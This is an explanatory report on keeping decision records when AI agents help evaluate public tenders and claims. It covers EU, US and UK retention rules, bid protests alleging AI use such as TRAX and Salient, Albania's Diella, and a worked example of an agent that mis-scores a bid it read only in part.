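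Sixty decisions at two hours each take 120 hours, plus the second person's time. By comparison, reading all 800,000 steps the agent takes in a year, at one minute per step, would take 13,333 hours, or about eight full-time jobs. Most of that time would go to routine lookups in claims that nobody disputes.

A random sample can miss a short-lived problem. If a faulty version of the agent runs for one month, only about five of the year's 60 sampled decisions will come from that month. The city should therefore reconstruct a few extra decisions after each major update and report them separately from the random sample.

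The acceptance drill tests the records, but a decision can be wrong even when its records are complete. To test whether the investigator notices faults, the city can add ten claims with planted ones, such as a translation without a date or an out-of-date rent table. The investigator should know that some claims contain faults but not which ones. If the investigator reconstructs all ten but notices only four of the faults, the city has good records but needs better training or a clearer display.

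When a decision fails the drill, the city should record the reason, such as a missing step or a supplier's refusal to release its log. It should also decide that claim again, because it could not defend the original decision on appeal. At acceptance, the contract can allow the city to withhold the final payment until the integrator has fixed the cause and a fresh sample passes.

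## Keeping the file when software helps run a tender

Like the refused housing claimant, a company that loses a public contract wants to know why, and the public body holds the records. The duty to keep a tender file predates AI tools and applies whether people or software made the decisions.

Software can now draft a tender's requirements, check whether suppliers are eligible and score their bids. The US Army, for example, has used a program called DORA (Determination of Responsibility Assistant) for several years to collect a bidder's registration and performance records for the contracting officer.

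### What the file must contain

Article 84 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires public buyers to keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage. This includes records of communications with companies, internal deliberations, and the preparation of the tender documents. If a software agent drafted the requirements from one supplier's brochure, the brochure belongs in the file, since the requirements may favour that supplier.

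The buyer must also write a report on each contract. *Article 84 Individual reports on procedures for the award of contracts* (Better Regulation, 2014) requires the report to include the contract's subject and value, the results of supplier selection, and the reasons the buyer rejected some companies and chose the winning bid. If software excluded a company over unpaid tax, the buyer needs a copy of the company's entry in the tax register as it stood that day.

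When an agent scores bids, the hardest term to apply is "internal deliberations". If the evaluators simply adopted the agent's drafts, throwing those drafts away would leave no deliberation in the file, though a buyer could argue that they need not be kept because only people deliberate.

US federal agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government has been rewriting since 2025. The new Part 4, in *FAR Overhaul*, requires the file to record the purchase's history in enough detail to support every action and supply the essential facts for reviews and litigation. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* notes that the rewrite moved the detailed best practices on contract files out of Part 4. Agencies have applied the new text through temporary deviations. Formal rulemaking began in June, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*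 (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Before the FAR rewrite, agencies kept contract files for six years after final payment, as Taft's *Revised Government Contract File Retention Policy* explains. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Retention Periods* (2015) copied that period into the FAR from a National Archives schedule, so rewriting the FAR does not by itself shorten the period.

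The UK's Procurement Act 2023 has governed most new tenders outside Scotland since February 2025. Section 98 requires buyers to keep the records they consider sufficient to explain their material decisions, along with their pre-contract communications with suppliers. Before publishing the award notice, the buyer must generally also send each assessed bidder a summary that explains the score on each criterion, which it could not write from the scores alone.

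The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical five-year contract that the buyer awards and signs in June 2027 and finishes paying for in June 2032.

| Rules | Core content | Minimum period | Earliest disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 84 | Justification for decisions at all stages, and a written report | Three years from award | June 2030 |
| US, FAR and National Archives schedule | Full history of the purchase and support for each action | Six years after final payment | June 2038 |
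| UK, Procurement Act 2023 | Explanation of material decisions, and communications with suppliers | Three years from signing | June 2030 |

The European and British minimum retention periods allow a buyer to destroy the evaluation records two years before this contract ends. If the buyer did so, and someone discovered in 2031 that the agent had misread bids in other tenders, nobody could check whether it had misread them in this one too. The buyer should keep the agent's records at least until the contract ends.

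On 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would repeal the directive (Europalov, *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)*, 2026). Jones Day expects more automated checks of the grounds for excluding suppliers, so software would make more of the decisions that the file has to justify (*Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*). The target for concluding negotiations is the end of 2027 (European Parliament, *Public Procurement Act*, 2026). Until a new regulation applies, buyers have to follow Article 84.

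### When the AI Act does not apply

The AI Act's high-risk rules usually don't cover a tool that scores companies' bids, but they may cover one that assesses people. For example, an agent that ranks freelancers' CVs for a staffing contract may fall under the entry on recruitment, and one that rates a sole trader's creditworthiness may fall under the entry on credit.

If the tool is not high-risk, Article 12 does not require its supplier to build in logging, so the supplier can lawfully sell a scoring tool that saves no logs. The buyer also has no six-month minimum for keeping logs, and the losing bidder cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

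The buyer must justify the award under Article 84 of Directive 2014/24/EU, even if only the software supplier could have recorded the scoring. The buyer should therefore make logging a condition of buying the tool. The GDPR also applies to any staff CVs in the bids.

In the United States, the equivalent question is whether bid evaluation is "high-impact" under OMB's memorandum M-25-21. The lawyer David Timm points out in Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) that few civilian agencies report it as high-impact. He concludes that agencies either lack the minimum safeguards or have not disclosed them. An agency that avoids the label by arguing that its evaluators made the real decision would need records of what the evaluators did.

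### Albania's Diella and a tool that saves nothing

Albania has made the most far-reaching promise. In September 2025 it named an AI system, Diella, as a minister. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), Diella would manage and award all government tenders to private companies. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) describes a smaller role, overseeing procurement contracts. A system that awards contracts needs a record of its reasons for each award, while one that oversees them needs a record of its warnings and how officials responded.

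Both reports date from the announcement, so they describe plans. The presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a person remains answerable for it.

SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency* also quotes Rama's promise that every interaction will be "fully transparent and traceable". The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* accepts that this could rule out corruption "in theory". But the official who writes the software's instructions can still take a bribe, so a useful file would contain every version of the instructions and the name of whoever changed them.

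US Special Operations Command has been more modest about its AI tool, but its handling of records is more worrying. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* examines one of its solicitations, which told bidders that AI might summarise proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make all final judgements, but the solicitation also stated, "Any generated report data is not saved."

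There is a respectable argument for not saving an AI summary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests against federal awards, has long let agencies discard evaluators' rough notes if the final evaluation is well documented, and an AI summary could be seen as another rough note.

The comparison works if the evaluator reads the whole bid and uses the summary only as a check, but not if the tool finds the weaknesses and the evaluator confirms them. In that case, nobody can tell an independent judgement from a copied one without seeing the tool's original output. Keeping that output would be little burden to the agency, apart from the risk that a losing bidder finds a mistake in it.

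### Protests over evaluators' use of AI

A federal bid dispute, GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), shows how hard it is to prove that evaluators relied on AI. Salient had lost a defence agency's cloud services order to a rival whose price was about $78 million lower. It alleged that the agency had used AI in place of its evaluators. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed the quotations. Salient did not respond to that point, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it. A company that has seen no record of the tool has little evidence with which to rebut such a statement.

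The other dispute concerns a contract for support services at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. TRAX International bid $420 million and lost to Southwest Range Services, which bid $449 million. Both had the top rating for mission capability, but the Army preferred the winner's technical strengths. It had also assigned TRAX's proposal a weakness because the company planned to "mirror" the range's organisational structure when it took over existing staff.

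TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army conceded that assigning the weakness was a mistake. GAO still rejected the protest in May (*TRAX International Corporation*, 2026) because the official who chose the winner had not relied on the weakness when comparing the bids. GAO's decision does not mention AI.

In late July, TRAX took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims and called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination". Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that the Army says the official who made the award did not use AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX says the Army would not disclose whether the evaluation board had used it. This matters because, according to TRAX, the official simply adopted the board's findings.

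The mistake alone doesn't prove TRAX's AI allegation, though the allegation may be true. The word "mirroring" did appear in TRAX's proposal, and a tired human evaluator can also attach a phrase to the wrong section. The board's drafts, with a note of who or what wrote each one, would probably settle this. No ruling on the allegation had emerged by early December 2026.

Agencies have lost cases because they documented their evaluations poorly, even when no one alleged that they had used AI. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes *Eleit Technology v. United States*, decided in January. The Army's worksheets mostly repeated the definition of "acceptable" and recorded that the proposals met the requirements. The Court of Federal Claims could not connect the ratings to anything in the proposals, and it blocked the order. The same month, GAO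 upheld protests by Amentum and SOS International because the Defense Intelligence Agency had not adequately documented its technical evaluation.

PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first protest about AI to succeed will do so over missing documentation. That seems likely, because a protester needs evidence from inside the agency to prove a hallucination but can show from the file alone that a score has no recorded reason.

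Evaluators may also use chatbots without permission. National Law Review calls this "shadow AI" and suggests that the first sign of it may come in a debriefing, where an agency explains the result to a bidder. Every evaluator should therefore sign a short statement that names any AI tool they used or confirms that they used none. Signed statements from each member of the Army's board would have answered TRAX's question.

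### Five bids and a sheet of scores

Suppose a city invites bids to maintain its council homes for five years. Price is worth 40 marks, repair methods 30, staffing 20 and environmental measures 10. Ordinary software calculates the price marks as 40 times the lowest price divided by the bidder's price. An agent scores the other criteria, and two officers approve the results.

| Bidder | Bid | Price (40) | Methods (30) | Staffing (20) | Environment (10) | Total |
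|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | €4.0m | 40.0 | 18 | 12 | 5 | 75.0 |
| Birch | €4.2m | 38.1 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 83.1 |
| Cedar | €4.4m | 36.4 | 27 | 16 | 6 | 85.4 |
| Elm | €4.8m | 33.3 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 83.3 |
| Pine | €5.0m | 32.0 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 76.0 |

Cedar wins, and Birch, 2.3 marks behind, asks why it received only 14 for staffing. The city opens the file and finds only this table.

Anyone can check the five price scores by repeating the calculation, but the other 15 scores have no reasons to support them. Under Article 55 of the directive, the city has at most 15 days from Birch's request to give the reasons for rejecting Birch's bid and the relative advantages of Cedar's. In practice the city needs them sooner, because EU law also requires a summary of the reasons in the award notice, and the standstill, the pause before the city may sign, can be as short as ten days.

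If the city asked the agent now to explain the score of 14, it would get only an explanation written after the fact, which it could not honestly present as the reason for the award.

If the evaluators had saved their work, they could have found the mistake in an afternoon. The tool passed only the first 30 pages of each bid to the agent. Birch's night rota was on page 34, so the agent deducted three marks for a lack of night cover. With those marks restored, Birch scores 86.1 and beats Cedar by 0.7.

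| What to save | What it would have contained | What Birch may normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | Staffing, 20 marks, including night cover | Everything, since the city published them |
| Prompt, and the date the city fixed it | Deduct three marks if there is no night cover | The prompt, unless part of it is a genuine trade secret |
| Model version and settings | Model 4.1, with a limit of 30 pages | Everything |
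| Text that the agent received | Pages 1–30 of Birch's 41-page bid | The text from its own bid |
| Draft scores and reasons, from every run | "No night cover found", 14 marks | Drafts about its own bid |
| Human changes, with names, times and reasons | Birch's 14 unchanged, Cedar raised from 15 to 16 | Changes to its own scores, and a summary of the reasons for Cedar's |

The date of the prompt matters legally. In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a buyer cannot, in principle, settle its evaluation method after opening the bids. The prompt contains part of that method, so the city should finish and save it before anyone sees a bid. If an officer rewords the prompt partway through scoring, the agent should rescore all five bids with the new wording, and the file should show that the change didn't alter the published criteria.

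The city should also keep the runs it discards, so that nobody can repeat the scoring until a favoured bidder wins.

In an interview with Federal News Network, lawyer Ira Rushing argued that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. Signing times and changed scores are only partial evidence of such a review, so officers should also write a sentence about each score in their own words and cite the page of the bid that supports it.

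Once Birch's missing page is found, the officers should score staffing again for all five bids from the full text, because other bids may also have been longer than 30 pages. They should record why they rescored the bids and start a new standstill period if the result changes. Finding the page does not entitle the city to add three marks to Birch's score and declare a new winner. If the city has already signed with Cedar, Birch's main remedy may be damages.

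### What confidentiality allows the city to disclose

Article 21 of the directive generally forbids the city from disclosing information that a bidder has designated as confidential, such as trade secrets. The city may also withhold details that would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests or fair competition. But it can't use confidentiality or commercial harm as a reason to tell Birch nothing. In a 2021 case about a Lithuanian waste contract, the Court of Justice held that a buyer that withholds confidential information must still, as far as possible, communicate its essential content in neutral form.

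The city could tell Birch that Cedar scored 16 because it promised a two-hour response at night and a supervisor for each district. It should leave out Cedar's staff names, wages and subcontractors' prices. GAO's published decision on TRAX similarly deletes the name of a training system the winner uses but still explains why the Army valued the winner's approach to keeping knowledge within the workforce.

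In American bid protests, a protester's lawyers can often see more than their client. GAO may admit them under a protective order, which lets them read a competitor's material but forbids them to pass it on. Where a court offers a similar arrangement, the city should have both the full record and the version for Birch ready.

How the city runs the agent affects how easily it can separate one bidder's records from another's. If the agent reads all five bids in one conversation, its comments on Birch may contain details of Cedar's rota, and someone will have to redact every page. The agent may also attribute one company's plan to another. A separate run for each bid and each quality criterion produces 15 short records, and the city can give Birch the three about its own bid almost in full. Separate runs may be less consistent with each other, so the officers would still have to compare the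 bids side by side and save their notes.

Sending a bid to the agent can breach confidentiality. An evaluator who pastes Cedar's proposal into a public chatbot has given it to an outside company, possibly on terms that allow the company to keep it or train on it. The city should permit only tools whose contracts prohibit this, and name the permitted tool in the tender documents so that bidders can object before they submit.
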